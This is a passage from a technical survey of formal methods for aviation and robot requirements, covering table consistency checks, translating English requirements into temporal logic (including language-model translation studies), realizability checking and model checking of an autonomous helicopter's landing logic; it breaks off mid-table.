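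Engineers can remove a false alarm by supplying the missing fact. In the reactor example, two transitions would conflict only if the pressure were both below a limit called Low and at or above another called Permit. This is impossible because Permit is higher than Low. Once the check relies on that fact, the fact becomes one of the assumptions in D, and anyone who later changes the limits has to make sure Permit is still higher than Low.

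### When the number of cases grows

Every additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so a large table could take far too long to check. SCR reduces the problem by dividing the logic into modes and checking small parts separately. In the second A-7 experiment, the tool examined 4,319 pairs of conditions, and only 1,691 needed real logical analysis. A pair involved 5.7 entries on average and 18 at most. Even 18 independent yes-or-no variables have only 262,144 combinations, few enough for a computer to check. All the checks in both experiments took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time.

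Searching the states of a whole system takes much more computation. *Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN* describes an attempt to check a flight guidance specification for completeness and consistency with the model checker SPIN. The specification had too many states to search exhaustively, so the project searched only some of them. This partial search found some subtle errors, but it could not show that no others remained.

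Tables that refer to earlier values are difficult for another reason. Menghi, Balai and colleagues (2024), in *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, use a simplified speed controller for a car as an example:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| Throttle > 0 | Speed = previous speed + throttle |
| Previous speed = 160 | Speed < 160 |
| Throttle < 0 | Speed < previous speed |

If the car is at 160 km/h and the throttle is positive, the speed must both rise above 160 and fall below it. If the throttle is zero at any other speed, no row applies. The last two rows can also apply together, but this is harmless because any speed below 160 satisfies both. In tables like this, an overlap is a fault only if no outcome satisfies all the rows that apply.

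Menghi and colleagues showed that checking such tables is undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every table. They then tested a tool on 160 tables with a two-hour limit. The tool could establish whether the tables were complete and could find contradictions, but it could not confirm within the limit that a table was consistent. Confirming consistency is harder because it requires ruling out contradictions in every possible sequence of inputs, rather than finding a single example. The eight landing assessments avoid this difficulty because they do not refer to earlier values.

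### Comparison with manual inspection

Two teams reviewed the revised A-7 document before it was published, one of computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, including Labaw, and one of engineers who maintained the flight program. Both missed the errors that the tool later found.

The errors in the smaller tables were all missing cases. Heitmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because a reader can spot an overlap from the table alone, but has to know every value a variable can take to spot a gap. The A-7 document gave those values elsewhere, and sometimes left them out. This does not explain the 57 overlaps in the mode tables, which seem more likely to be due to the length of those tables.

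Manual checking also takes time away from more useful work. Reviewers of the shutdown systems at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada checked tables by hand in documents that weighed 40 kilograms. The software engineer David Parnas observed that they spent too much effort on simple properties, which distracted them from harder questions about safety.

The A-7 figures are good evidence that a tool can find errors that careful readers miss, but they do not measure how well the tool or the readers find errors overall. The researchers counted the errors the tool found after the inspections. They did not report how many errors the reviewers had already removed, or how many of those the tool would have caught. They also cite a 1994 experiment by Adam Porter and Lawrence Votta on SCR specifications, but it compared three inspection methods with one another.

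Heitmeyer and colleagues expect a tool and an inspection together to find more errors than either would alone. This is plausible because a table can pass both tests and still contain the wrong outcome. For example, the landing specification has no fuel check during the approach, yet it passes both tests because SWEEP is either valid or invalid and each result leads to one next state. A pilot reading the table might well ask what happens if the fuel runs low.

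## Translating English requirements into logic without changing their meaning

The tables in the previous section specify what a helicopter should do at a single moment. Many safety requirements instead concern what happens over time. For example, a condition must hold throughout the descent, or one event must follow another. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic so that a tool can check them, but the tool checks only the formula. If the translation from English changed the meaning, the tool may prove something other than the original requirement.

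### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the most widely used kind, treats a flight as an endless sequence of steps, which might be the cycles of the control computer. At each step, a basic statement such as "SWEEP is valid" is either true or false. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, use four temporal operators. For any two statements p and q:

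- **Always**, G p (or □p): p is true now and at every later step.
- **Eventually**, F p (or ◇p): p is true now or at some later step.
- **Next**, X p: p is true at the next step.
- **Until**, p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

This version of "until" is called strong until, because q has to happen. Weak until, p W q, also accepts a sequence in which q never happens and p stays true forever. "Hold position until cleared to descend" is normally a weak until, since the clearance may never come.

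LTL has no clock, so to express "within five seconds", an engineer has to count steps or use a version with deadlines, such as metric temporal logic.

### A clear zone of 10 metres

*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, describes flight tests of AACUS (Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System), the UH-1 helicopter that carried the TALOS decision engine. The paper gives the clear landing zone as a circle 10 m in diameter in its description of the software, but 10 m in radius in its description of the contract.

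Suppose an engineer has to translate "the helicopter shall touch down only in a clear zone of 10 m". Let t mean "the helicopter is touching down" and let r be the radius of the clear zone in metres. If 10 m is the diameter, the formula is

G(t → r ≥ 5)

and if it is the radius, the formula is

G(t → r ≥ 10)

The smaller circle covers 79 square metres and the larger one covers 314. Costello and colleagues give the UH-1's rotor arc as 24 feet 1.6 inches, or about 7.4 m, which must be a radius because the rotor is about 48 feet across. The blades would therefore reach more than 2 m beyond the edge of the smaller circle.

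Both passages also require 10 m between the zone and any obstacle. The nearest obstacle must therefore be at least 15 m from the centre on the diameter reading and 20 m on the radius reading, so a boulder 17 m away is acceptable only on the diameter reading. The passage about the software gives the total as 20 m, which fits a radius, so "diameter" is probably a slip. But the passages describe different things, and if both are accurate, the software did not meet the contract. Somebody would have to check the code to find out, because a logic tool would accept either formula.

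### Breaking off an approach

The order of events can be ambiguous too. Costello and colleagues write that if SWEEP became invalid during an approach, TALOS would wave off, meaning abandon the approach, and fly the escape route back to a hold point. Let i mean "SWEEP is invalid while the helicopter is between the hold point and the ground", e "the helicopter is flying the escape route" and h "the helicopter is at the hold point". An engineer could reasonably write any of these:

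- G(i → e): whenever SWEEP is invalid, the helicopter is flying the escape route.
- G(i → (e U h)): once SWEEP is invalid, the helicopter flies the escape route until it reaches the hold point.
- G(i → F h): once SWEEP is invalid, the helicopter eventually reaches the hold point.

They give different verdicts on the same flights:

| What happens | G(i → e) | G(i → (e U h)) | G(i → F h) |
|---|---|---|---|
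| A deer enters the landing zone, and the helicopter flies straight back to the hold point | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The deer soon leaves, and the helicopter breaks off its escape and lands | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The helicopter keeps descending towards the deer for 20 seconds, then flies back to the hold point | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In Costello and Xu's state machine, a failed SWEEP check always leads back to state A, so "until" is the right choice. Without the state machine, an engineer would have to ask a pilot whether a helicopter may resume an approach once the deer has gone.

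The formula must also specify how quickly the escape must begin. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) point out in *LTLGUARD* that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at any time after that. For the wave-off, the same-step version may be too strict, because a computer that reads its sensors in one cycle may not be able to respond until the next. The "any time" version is far too loose because it sets no deadline for the escape.

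### Structured English in NASA's FRET

NASA's Ames Research Center developed FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) so that engineers could write restricted English and leave the formulas to a program. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, divide a sentence in this language, FRETISH, into six fields:

| Field | What it fixes | If the engineer leaves it out |
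|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode in which the requirement applies | It applies all the time |
| Condition | What brings the requirement into force | It is in force throughout the scope |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | Not allowed |
| Shall | A fixed keyword | Not allowed |
| Timing | When the response must be true | "Eventually" |
| Response | What must be true | Not allowed |

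Later versions have an optional seventh field for a probability. Chakraborty and colleagues used it to turn "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions into a probability of at least 0.9.

One of Giannakopoulou and colleagues' examples is "in roll_hold mode RollAutopilot shall always satisfy autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode". In essence, this becomes

G(roll_hold → (autopilot_engaged ∧ no_other_lateral_mode))

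The wave-off requirement could be written as "upon sweep_invalid DecisionEngine shall until at_hold_point satisfy flying_escape_route". FRET uses weak until, as Etumi and colleagues note, so a helicopter that flew along its escape route for ever would comply. An engineer who wants it to reach the hold point has to add a requirement that it does. The default timing can also be misread. "Upon sweep_invalid DecisionEngine shall satisfy wave_off" has no timing word, so it lets the helicopter wave off at any later time, even though the wording sounds urgent.

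FRET builds each formula from a template. Its developers prepared one template for each combination of scope, condition and timing, and the tool fills in the engineer's terms. To test the templates, a separate program generates example sequences, uses the definition of FRETISH to determine whether each should pass, and compares that result with the formula's.

Each template has a future-time and a past-time version, and the program also checks that the two agree. Past-time formulas refer only to what has already happened, which suits software that watches a system as it runs. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a method for monitoring robots that feeds FRET's past-time output to a tool called Ogma.

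All this shows that the formula matches the FRETISH sentence. Only the user can judge whether the sentence matches what they meant, and FRET helps in three ways. It restates the requirement in ordinary English. It draws a diagram with a grey box for the period when the requirement applies and a green band where the response must be true. It also has a simulator where the user switches each signal on and off along a timeline and sees whether the requirement passes or fails.

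An example from NASA's training slides shows why the simulator is useful. The English requirement is "the altitude hold autopilot shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected". The slides translate it as "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". But a FRETISH condition takes effect at the moment it becomes true, and "always" without a scope continues indefinitely. Taken strictly, the translation requires the autopilot to keep maintaining altitude after the pilot has switched altitude hold off.

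Slides from 2024, also by NASA, use a safer form: "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude". Here the "if" is part of the response, so the condition is checked at every step, and the autopilot no longer has to maintain altitude once altitude hold is off. A user who switched altitude_hold on and then off in the simulator would see the difference.

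Engineers using FRET still have to rewrite every requirement in FRETISH and match its terms to the software's variables by hand, as Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) note in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*. They also note that FRETISH cannot express some things directly, such as counting events. A rule like "return to base after the third aborted approach" would therefore need an extra variable to keep the count.

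Meaning is most easily lost when the English is rewritten. Etumi and colleagues collected 116 requirements for space missions and often had to infer timing that the English left out. One requirement for the Perseverance rover's Mars landing is to use position information to deploy the parachute once the velocity is safe. In their FRETISH version, the parachute deploys when "parachutedistance" is at or below a safe value. The mission's documents may justify omitting velocity, but the formula alone permits deployment at any speed.

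### From 88 requirements to 17 formal properties

Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015), in *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, tried to formalise requirements for the Transport Class Model, a NASA simulation of a twin-engine airliner. Nobody had written requirements for its autopilot, so NASA staff chose relevant ones from the American airworthiness regulations, and the team used Boeing 737 training manuals to make them more concrete.

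The 88 requirements for guidance, navigation and control yielded 20 properties. Three of these concerned parts that the simulation lacked, such as the spoilers, so only the other 17 were formalized.

Brat and colleagues explain how they narrowed the set of requirements, but do not give a reason for each one they left out. The simulation had no detailed model of navigation. Engineers already have well-understood mathematical methods for checking stability and manoeuvrability, so the team left those requirements out. Its tools were better suited to checking the logic that switches between autopilot modes and whether the controller sends the right kind of command. The drop from 88 requirements to 20 therefore mostly reflects the study's scope, and is weak evidence that the others could not be put into logic.

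The remaining requirements were still hard to translate. G-120, for example, required the guidance system to be "capable of climbing at a defined rate", limited by engine performance and airspeed. The team found two ways to read this limit. Suppose a pilot commands a climb of 3,000 feet per minute and the engines can manage only 2,000. If the limit applies to the climb, the aircraft should climb at 2,000. If it applies to the requirement itself, the requirement doesn't cover commands the engines cannot meet, so the aircraft could fly level. The team chose the first reading with help from their aerospace expert.

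They then had to replace "climbing", because the controller only reads sensors and sends commands. They checked roughly this property: if the flight path is shallower than the pilot has commanded, the controller increases its pitch command. They assumed that the aircraft then climbs more steeply, which is a matter of physics that experts confirmed but nobody proved. The final property leaves out engine performance and airspeed, but the check covers only commanded angles between 1 and 10, a range that may be meant to stand in for limits on them.

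The whole study took about three person-months. Finding the properties, formalising them and writing down the physical assumptions took 1.25 of those months, and running the verification took 0.2.

### Translation by language models

Because translation takes so much expert time, researchers have tried using large language models for it. Two studies by overlapping teams in China used real spacecraft requirements. In both, the model did badly when simply prompted to write LTL, and much better when it had to fill in a structure first.

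In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (December 2025), Ma, Wen and colleagues tested the Req2LTL method on 112 requirements for a sun-search controller and a propulsion system. A language model breaks each sentence into a tree, with phrases like "in valid mode" near the top and simple facts at the ends of the branches. A conventional program then uses fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. Two experts judged whether each formula was equivalent to a human-written reference formula.

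In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (April 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested AeroReq2LTL on 79 requirements for sun-search software. Experts could formalise 76 of them, and the other three were general summaries with nothing to check. AeroReq2LTL gives the model a dictionary that links engineering phrases to program variables, and a template with fields much like FRET's. The scoring was strict enough that a formula with "eventually" in place of "next" counted as wrong.

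| Model and release date | Requirements | Correct from a plain instruction | Correct with added structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 112 (Req2LTL) | 49 (44%) | 99 (88%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 112 (Req2LTL) | 39 (35%) | 97 (87%) |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 76 (AeroReq2LTL) | 12 (16%) | 59 (78%) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 76 (AeroReq2LTL) | 27 (36%) | 67 (88%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 76 (AeroReq2LTL) | 15 (20%) | 64 (84%) |

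These models were already old when the papers appeared, so the scores for a plain instruction are weak evidence of what current models can do. The two sets of requirements may also overlap, since both include sun-search software. The evidence that adding structure helps is stronger, because the benefit appears with every model. Adding structure took preparation, though. The AeroReq2LTL team built its dictionary from the documents of eight earlier software packages, and aerospace engineers reviewed it by hand.

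The typical error was combining the parts of a requirement incorrectly. In the Req2LTL study, GPT-4o with a plain instruction found 98.5% of the basic statements but often lost the timing or the nesting of conditions. Without the dictionary, AeroReq2LTL sometimes confused variables with similar names, such as flagSP and flagSPS. The full version with GPT-4o still produced formulas for all three summaries that should have had none.

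Tools mistranslated words for urgency in both studies. One requirement was to start a heading adjustment "as soon as possible" after a valid command. Req2LTL translated this as "eventually", but the experts wanted "next". Another requirement called for an "immediate" switch to a star tracker after a satellite signal was lost for more than 12.8 seconds. An older tool used for comparison in the AeroReq2LTL study translated "immediate" as "eventually" and omitted the 12.8-second threshold.

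The Req2LTL team left out requirements with explicit deadlines, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express elapsed time. Flight control has many such requirements, so the 88% figure does not cover an important part of the translation work.

The reference formulas may also be wrong. One requirement in the Req2LTL paper says that a navigation system shall use a weighted average of two modules' angles "unless" it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula translates "unless" as a strong until, which requires one of those two events to happen eventually. The formula therefore fails on a flight where the system averages correctly throughout and neither event happens. GPT-4o's formula holds on this flight, yet the paper treats it as incorrect. Using a weak until in the reference formula would have avoided the problem.

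Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested newer models at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. They took 15 requirements from seven public software documents and asked each of six models for five independent translations, 450 formulas in all. Each prompt included two worked examples. They judged the formulas by hand and accepted any that were logically equivalent to their own. The share of correct formulas was:

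| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 69% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% |

All six models date from 2025, and the paper appeared in August 2026. With only 15 requirements, small differences between the models' scores mean little. The scores are also not directly comparable with those from the spacecraft studies, because these requirements did not depend on tables of program variables.

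Length was a poor guide to difficulty. Every model got a complicated requirement about retrying a failed connection right every time, probably because its wording followed the "until" pattern closely. Only 17% of the translations were correct for a shorter requirement, which permits manual override except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that automatic mode is active, e and h are the two conditions, and p means that override is permitted. If EMCON is active, the left-hand side is false, so the formula requires nothing. A system that permits override during EMCON passes, although this is what the requirement was meant to prevent.

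The same mistake is easy to make in the landing specification. "The helicopter may land if the zone passes all eight assessments" does not forbid landing in a zone that fails one. The engineer needs "only if", which translates to G(land → all eight pass), with landing on the left of the implication.

### Catching a valid formula with the wrong meaning

A parser checks that brackets match and that each operator has the right number of parts, but a formula can pass these checks and still misstate the requirement. For example, G(t → r ≥ 5) and G(t → r ≥ 10) are both valid LTL, though they set different thresholds. In the Req2LTL study, GPT-4o wrote 112 formulas from a plain instruction, of which about 100 had valid syntax and only 49 were correct. Newcomb and Ochoa found two syntax errors among the 450 formulas, compared with 32 cases where part of the requirement was missing and 23 where a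 formula could pass even though the system had broken the requirement. Andresel and colleagues found a similar gap in a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, which wrote valid formulas 96% of the time and correct ones 69% of the time.

Both their tool and FRET can check whether formulas contradict each other. This check finds some errors, but it misses a wrong formula that is consistent with the others.

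Expert review can catch more, especially if the reviewers know different things. A specialist in robot-assisted dressing checked all of Chakraborty and colleagues' formal requirements for the intended behaviour, and a specialist in FRET checked them all for the notation. A good display also helps. Req2LTL draws its tree as a diagram, which engineers used to correct all 13 remaining errors within ten minutes. This suggests that the diagram helps engineers fix errors, but experts had already compared the formulas with the references, so the result does not show how quickly an engineer would notice an error without a reference.

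People who cannot read temporal logic can still judge whether a sequence of events meets a requirement. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of test problems in which each requirement comes with one sequence that should pass and one that should fail. A program can check whether a new translation accepts the first sequence and rejects the second.

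Two sequences may not be enough. For the wave-off, an obvious pair would be a helicopter that returns to the hold point when the deer appears and one that keeps descending. G(i → e) and G(i → (e U h)) both correctly accept the first and reject the second. Distinguishing the formulas requires a third sequence, in which the deer leaves and the helicopter resumes its landing.

A tool can search for such a flight automatically. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2025. It generates several readings of a requirement and shows the user sequences on which they differ, so a pilot could answer a question about a deer instead of a formula. But if LLMon interpreted the 10 m as a diameter in every reading, it would have no difference to show.

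## Checking that all the requirements can be met together

Engineers can translate every requirement into a formula correctly and still end up with a set that no controller could meet. A check for contradictions may miss this because it looks for just one sequence of events in which all the formulas hold, and that sequence may be a flight on which nothing goes wrong. On a real flight, the controller has to cope with whatever weather, sensor readings and landing zone conditions occur. A set of requirements is *realizable* if some controller could meet all of them whatever permitted inputs it receives.

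### A deer and a fuel shortage

The landing specification has no fuel check during the approach. Suppose an engineer adds one, so that the decision engine has to follow two rules:

- **Escape rule:** if SWEEP becomes invalid, fly the escape route at once.
- **Fuel rule:** if fuel falls below bingo, return to base at once.

The engine can command only one of these at a time. Both rules can hold on a flight where a deer enters the landing zone but there is plenty of fuel, or where fuel runs low over an empty field. But if the deer appears just as the fuel falls below bingo, any command breaks at least one rule.

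Comparing the two conditions, as in a table check, would find this conflict. Conflicts that develop over several steps are harder to judge. In Costello and Xu's state machine, a helicopter that starts an escape has to complete it, which adds another rule:

- **Persistence rule:** once on the escape route, keep flying it until the helicopter reaches the hold point.

Now the two events don't have to happen at the same time. The deer can appear and leave, and the fuel can fall below bingo while the helicopter is still flying to the hold point. A table that included the last command among its conditions would also show this overlap, but not whether a controller could avoid it.

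### Viable states

Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, answer that question by defining which states are *viable*. Let s be the current state, x an input and s′ the next state, which includes the controller's output. A(s, x) means that the assumptions permit input x in state s, and R(s, x, s′) means that the step from s to s′ meets all the requirements. Then

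Viable(s) = ∀x (A(s, x) → ∃s′ (R(s, x, s′) ∧ Viable(s′)))

A state is viable if, for every permitted input, some output meets the requirements and leads to another viable state. The requirements are realizable if at least one permitted starting state is viable.

The requirements can be met together only if some controller can satisfy them on every flight, responding to the current input without knowing the next one. It is not enough that, for every flight, some sequence of commands would satisfy them. The rule "start descending now if and only if the landing zone will be clear in ten seconds" shows the difference. After any flight, an investigator could work out which commands would have satisfied the rule, but no controller could reliably have given them at the time. Jackson and Zave exclude references to the future from specifications for the same reason.

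Since the definition refers to itself, a tool has to find the largest set of states that satisfies it, called the greatest fixed point. The tool starts with a set containing every state. In each round, it removes any state where, for some permitted input, no acceptable output leads to a state still in the set. It stops when a round removes nothing.

For the landing rules, the state is the last command (approach, escape or return). We assume for now that SWEEP is never invalid while fuel is below bingo, which excludes the simple conflict between the escape and fuel rules.

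1. The first round removes "escape". If fuel is below bingo and the helicopter has not reached the hold point, the persistence rule requires it to continue escaping and the fuel rule requires it to return to base. The other two states stay because every permitted input still has an acceptable command.
2. The second round removes "approach" and "return". If SWEEP becomes invalid in either state, the only acceptable command is "escape", which is no longer in the set.

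No states remain, so the rules are unrealizable. Without the assumption, the first round would have removed all three states.

One repair is a priority rule under which the aircraft returns to base when fuel is below bingo, unless the escape or persistence rule applies. The engineer can then drop the assumption and run the check again. Every input has an acceptable command in every state, so the first round removes no states and the rules are realizable.

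The check would also pass if the fuel rule took priority, so a pilot has to decide which order is safer. Escaping first seems sensible close to the ground, but it weakens the fuel rule, so the bingo figure now has to include enough fuel to fly the escape route before heading home. The repaired rules also don't require a helicopter to return to base if it never reaches the hold point.

### When there are too many states to list

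A tool cannot list every possible airspeed or amount of fuel the way it can list three states. When variables can take infinitely many values, realizability is undecidable in general, and the rounds may never end. Gacek and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They run it on an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying constraints that mix logic and arithmetic.

Their practical algorithm checks whether every path of n steps that meets the requirements can continue for one more step, whatever the next input is. It does this for paths from the starting states and for paths from any state. If all these checks succeed, the requirements are realizable. If a path from a starting state cannot continue, the tool reports that the requirements are unrealizable and shows the path as a counterexample.

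The algorithm can report a dead end even when a controller could meet all the rules. Suppose the rules allow a helicopter to enter a narrow canyon but forbid every manoeuvre once it is inside. A controller can meet the rules by staying out of the canyon, but the algorithm finds the path into it and raises a false alarm. Gacek and colleagues saw no false alarms in practice. The tool found 11 of 20 models realizable and seven unrealizable, and the researchers confirmed all seven unrealizable results by hand. The tool gave no answer for the other two models within 1,000 seconds.

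### The quad-redundant flight control system

The 20 models included part of a flight control system for the Transport Class Model, NASA's airliner simulation. The system has four redundant flight control computers. In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) wrote the requirements for its components as contracts, each with assumptions and guarantees, and used them to prove requirements for the whole system. Such a proof is useful only if somebody can build components that meet the contracts.

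One component, Output Signal Analysis and Selection (OSAS), sets the gain on the signals that go to the actuators. It had 17 requirements in English. Two of them were, in essence:

- **OSAS-S-170:** if the local cross-channel data link has failed, set the gain to 1.
- **OSAS-S-240:** if the data link has declared OSAS failed, set the gain to 0.

The realizability check produced a counterexample in which the link has failed and also reports that OSAS has failed, so the gain has to be both 1 and 0. Both the engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalized them had missed this conflict.

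According to Gacek and colleagues, the requirements lacked an assumption that a failed link will not report OSAS as failed. Adding that assumption removes the conflict, but a failed link might well send false reports, so engineers would need evidence of how the link behaves when it fails. A priority rule would not require that evidence, though engineers would still have to decide which gain is safer.

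Component requirements can be enough to prove a system's safety requirements and still be impossible to implement. In a classroom exercise, six teams of graduate students specified a microwave oven, and all six proved its system-level safety requirements from their component requirements. Only one team's component requirements could be implemented. Another team required the remaining cooking time to fall during cooking, but also to stay the same when the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. An earlier consistency check missed this error because it only checked that the requirements could be met for some inputs.

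Discovering late that requirements can't all be met together can lead to extensive rework. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015), a companion paper, reports that unrealizable contracts in the case studies eventually forced a total revision of each system's formalized requirements.

### The Lockheed Martin challenge problems

Lockheed Martin published ten problems based on flight control and vehicle management, each with English requirements and a model in Simulink, a widely used simulation tool. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020) expressed 69 of the 74 requirements in FRET's structured English. Two of the remaining five were unclear even to the team's domain expert. The model checker Kind 2 then checked 64 requirements against the models. It found that 23 held and 23 did not, and could not decide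 the other 18.

One failure came from a conflict between two requirements for an autopilot. From its "transition" state, the autopilot had to enter "standby" when the pilot was in control, and "nominal" when the system was supported and the sensor data were good. In the counterexample, all these conditions were true at once. The model entered "standby", which broke the requirement to enter "nominal".

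The team added "and the pilot is not in control" to the requirement for entering the nominal state, which gives the pilot priority. Kind 2 then proved that the model met the revised requirement. The conflict was discovered because a model already existed, whereas a realizability check needs only the requirements.

### Splitting the requirements into groups

FRET makes realizability checks easier by dividing the requirements into groups. It links any two requirements that mention the same output or internal variable, then puts all requirements connected by a chain of links in the same group. The escape and fuel rules belong together because both constrain the flight command. A landing-light rule could go in a separate group even if it also depended on SWEEP, because the controller can set the lights and the flight command independently.

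Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021) proved in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that the whole set is realizable exactly when every group is, provided that the groups share the same assumptions and these concern only inputs. If one group is unrealizable under these conditions, the whole set is too, and the engineer can look for the cause in that group.

FRET translates each group into Lustre, a language that describes how variables change from step to step, and passes the translation to a solver such as Kind 2. If the group is unrealizable, FRET can find the smallest sets of requirements that conflict and replay the counterexample in its simulator.

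The 2021 experiments used a related tool, JKind. These are some results from its slower algorithm, which avoids the false alarms described above:

| Component | Requirements | Groups | Time for the whole set | Time by group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot state machine (Lockheed Martin) | 13 | 3 | 1,525 s | 6.7 s | Unrealizable |
| Control loop regulators (Lockheed Martin) | 10 | 5 | 99.5 s | 5.7 s | Realizable |
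| Flight control computer (quad-redundant) | 79 | 38 | Over 12 hours | 16.4 s | Realizable |
| OSAS (quad-redundant) | 190 | 21 | Over 12 hours | 641 s | Unrealizable |
| Beaver aircraft autopilot (Lockheed Martin) | 13 | 3 | Over 12 hours | 8.7 s for two groups, over 12 hours for the third | Unknown |

How engineers write requirements affects how long the check takes. The flight control computer originally had nine long requirements, each joining many conditions with "and". They formed seven groups, and the check still timed out on one of them. Splitting the nine into 79 short requirements with the same overall meaning let the check finish in seconds.

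Grouping also exposed a mistake in OSAS. One of its guarantees mentioned only inputs, so the component had no way to make it true. If such a statement is true, it belongs among the assumptions.

A timeout doesn't show whether the requirements are realizable. The Beaver autopilot's third group involved non-linear arithmetic, which solvers handle poorly, so its requirements may or may not contain a conflict. The results for the two groups that passed are still useful, because an engineer can set those groups aside and concentrate on the third.

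### The dressing robot

Chakraborty and colleagues used FRET and Kind 2 to check their requirements for the dressing robot, one category at a time, across six categories such as safety and communication. In the safety category, four groups of requirements were unrealizable, and Kind 2 timed out on two more and crashed on another. Three other categories also had errors at the first time step, which the researchers attribute to missing assumptions about how the robot starts.

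The check also found a conflict about confirming commands. Under one requirement, the robot had to confirm ambiguous or risky commands immediately. Under two others, it had to use several means of communication before confirming, one when speech was incomplete and the other when background noise was too loud. The researchers proposed requiring several means of communication before confirming ambiguous or risky commands as well. They ran the check again but did not report whether this change resolved the conflict.

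Both requirements about using several means of communication had to hold with a probability of more than 0.9, but FRET drops the probability for this check, so the robot has to comply every time. A controller that meets this stricter version also meets the original. But if the stricter version is unrealizable, the original might still be realizable, because it allows the robot occasional lapses.

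Checking by category could also have missed conflicts between requirements in different categories, even if every category had passed. Three identical formal requirements appear in more than one category, so the categories share variables and such conflicts were possible. FRET's own grouping avoids this problem if engineers apply it to the whole set.

### Assumptions that hide a conflict

An engineer can make the original escape and fuel rules pass by assuming that SWEEP is never invalid while fuel is below bingo, but nothing about deer or fuel tanks makes this true. In the extreme case, if the assumptions permit no inputs at all, any guarantees are vacuously realizable, provided that some starting state is allowed.

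Pressburger, Katis and colleagues describe a more realistic case in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*. NASA's concept aircraft cruises on its wings and lands on lifting rotors. The requirements gave it a limited number of time steps to slow from 120 knots and switch to rotor-borne flight, which it could enter only at a ground speed of 20 knots or less. Its speed could change by at most 10 knots per step. The check correctly showed that 10 steps were too few and 11 were enough.

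The researchers then added wind of up to 30 knots. They expected the requirements to become unrealizable, because an aircraft with no airspeed in a 30-knot tailwind still moves over the ground at 30 knots. But the check passed, and a sample run showed that the aircraft was flying backwards through the air to cancel out the wind. Once they required its airspeed to stay at or above zero, the check failed, even with 16 steps.

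They made it pass again, within 13 steps, by assuming that the wind never exceeds 20 knots. The aircraft still cannot meet the requirements in a 25-knot tailwind, but the contract no longer covers that case. The assumption is reasonable if operators keep the aircraft out of stronger winds. However, the paper describes a wind monitor with a limit of 30 knots, which would give no warning at 25.

Declaring a variable as an output can also hide an assumption. The requirements were unrealizable when the switch to hover control was an input, because the switch might never happen. They became realizable when the researchers made it an output. If a pilot controls the switch in the real aircraft, this result depends on an unwritten assumption that the pilot will select hover control in time.

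## Searching every state of the decision logic with a model checker

A realizability check shows whether some controller could meet the requirements. Costello and Xu have already designed a controller for the landing task, a seven-state machine, so an engineer also needs to know whether that machine meets them. A model checker determines this by going through everything the machine could do.

The engineer supplies a model, which describes the possible states and the steps between them, and a property, usually a temporal logic formula. The checker starts from the initial states and follows every step the model allows, then repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) describes three possible results: the checker completes the search and finds no violation,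 it produces a counterexample, or it runs out of time or memory before reaching an answer.

A counterexample may come from an error in the design, a formula that doesn't express what the engineer meant, or a model that misrepresents the design. The engineer has to work out which of these is wrong, correct it and run the check again.

### The missing fuel transitions

A small model of the landing task needs four variables: the decision engine's current state (A to G), whether fuel is below bingo, whether SWEEP is valid, and whether an ingress route exists. Fuel can fall below bingo at any step but cannot rise again, because the helicopter does not refuel during the task. The SWEEP and route variables can change at every step. The four variables have 7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 56 combinations, of which 52 can arise. The other four, in which the helicopter is returning to base with fuel at or above bingo,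 cannot arise because no transition leads to them.

In state A, a helicopter with less than bingo fuel goes home. Suppose an engineer wants this to apply throughout the task:

G((low ∧ ¬landed) → X home)

Here "low" means that fuel is below bingo, "landed" means state F and "home" means state G. Whenever fuel is low and the helicopter has not landed, its next state must be the return to base. The published machine breaks this rule on the following flight:

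| Step | State | Fuel | SWEEP | What the helicopter does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Enough | Valid | Starts looking for a landing zone |
| 2 | B | Enough | Valid | Accepts a landing zone |
| 3 | C | Enough | Valid | Plans its route in |
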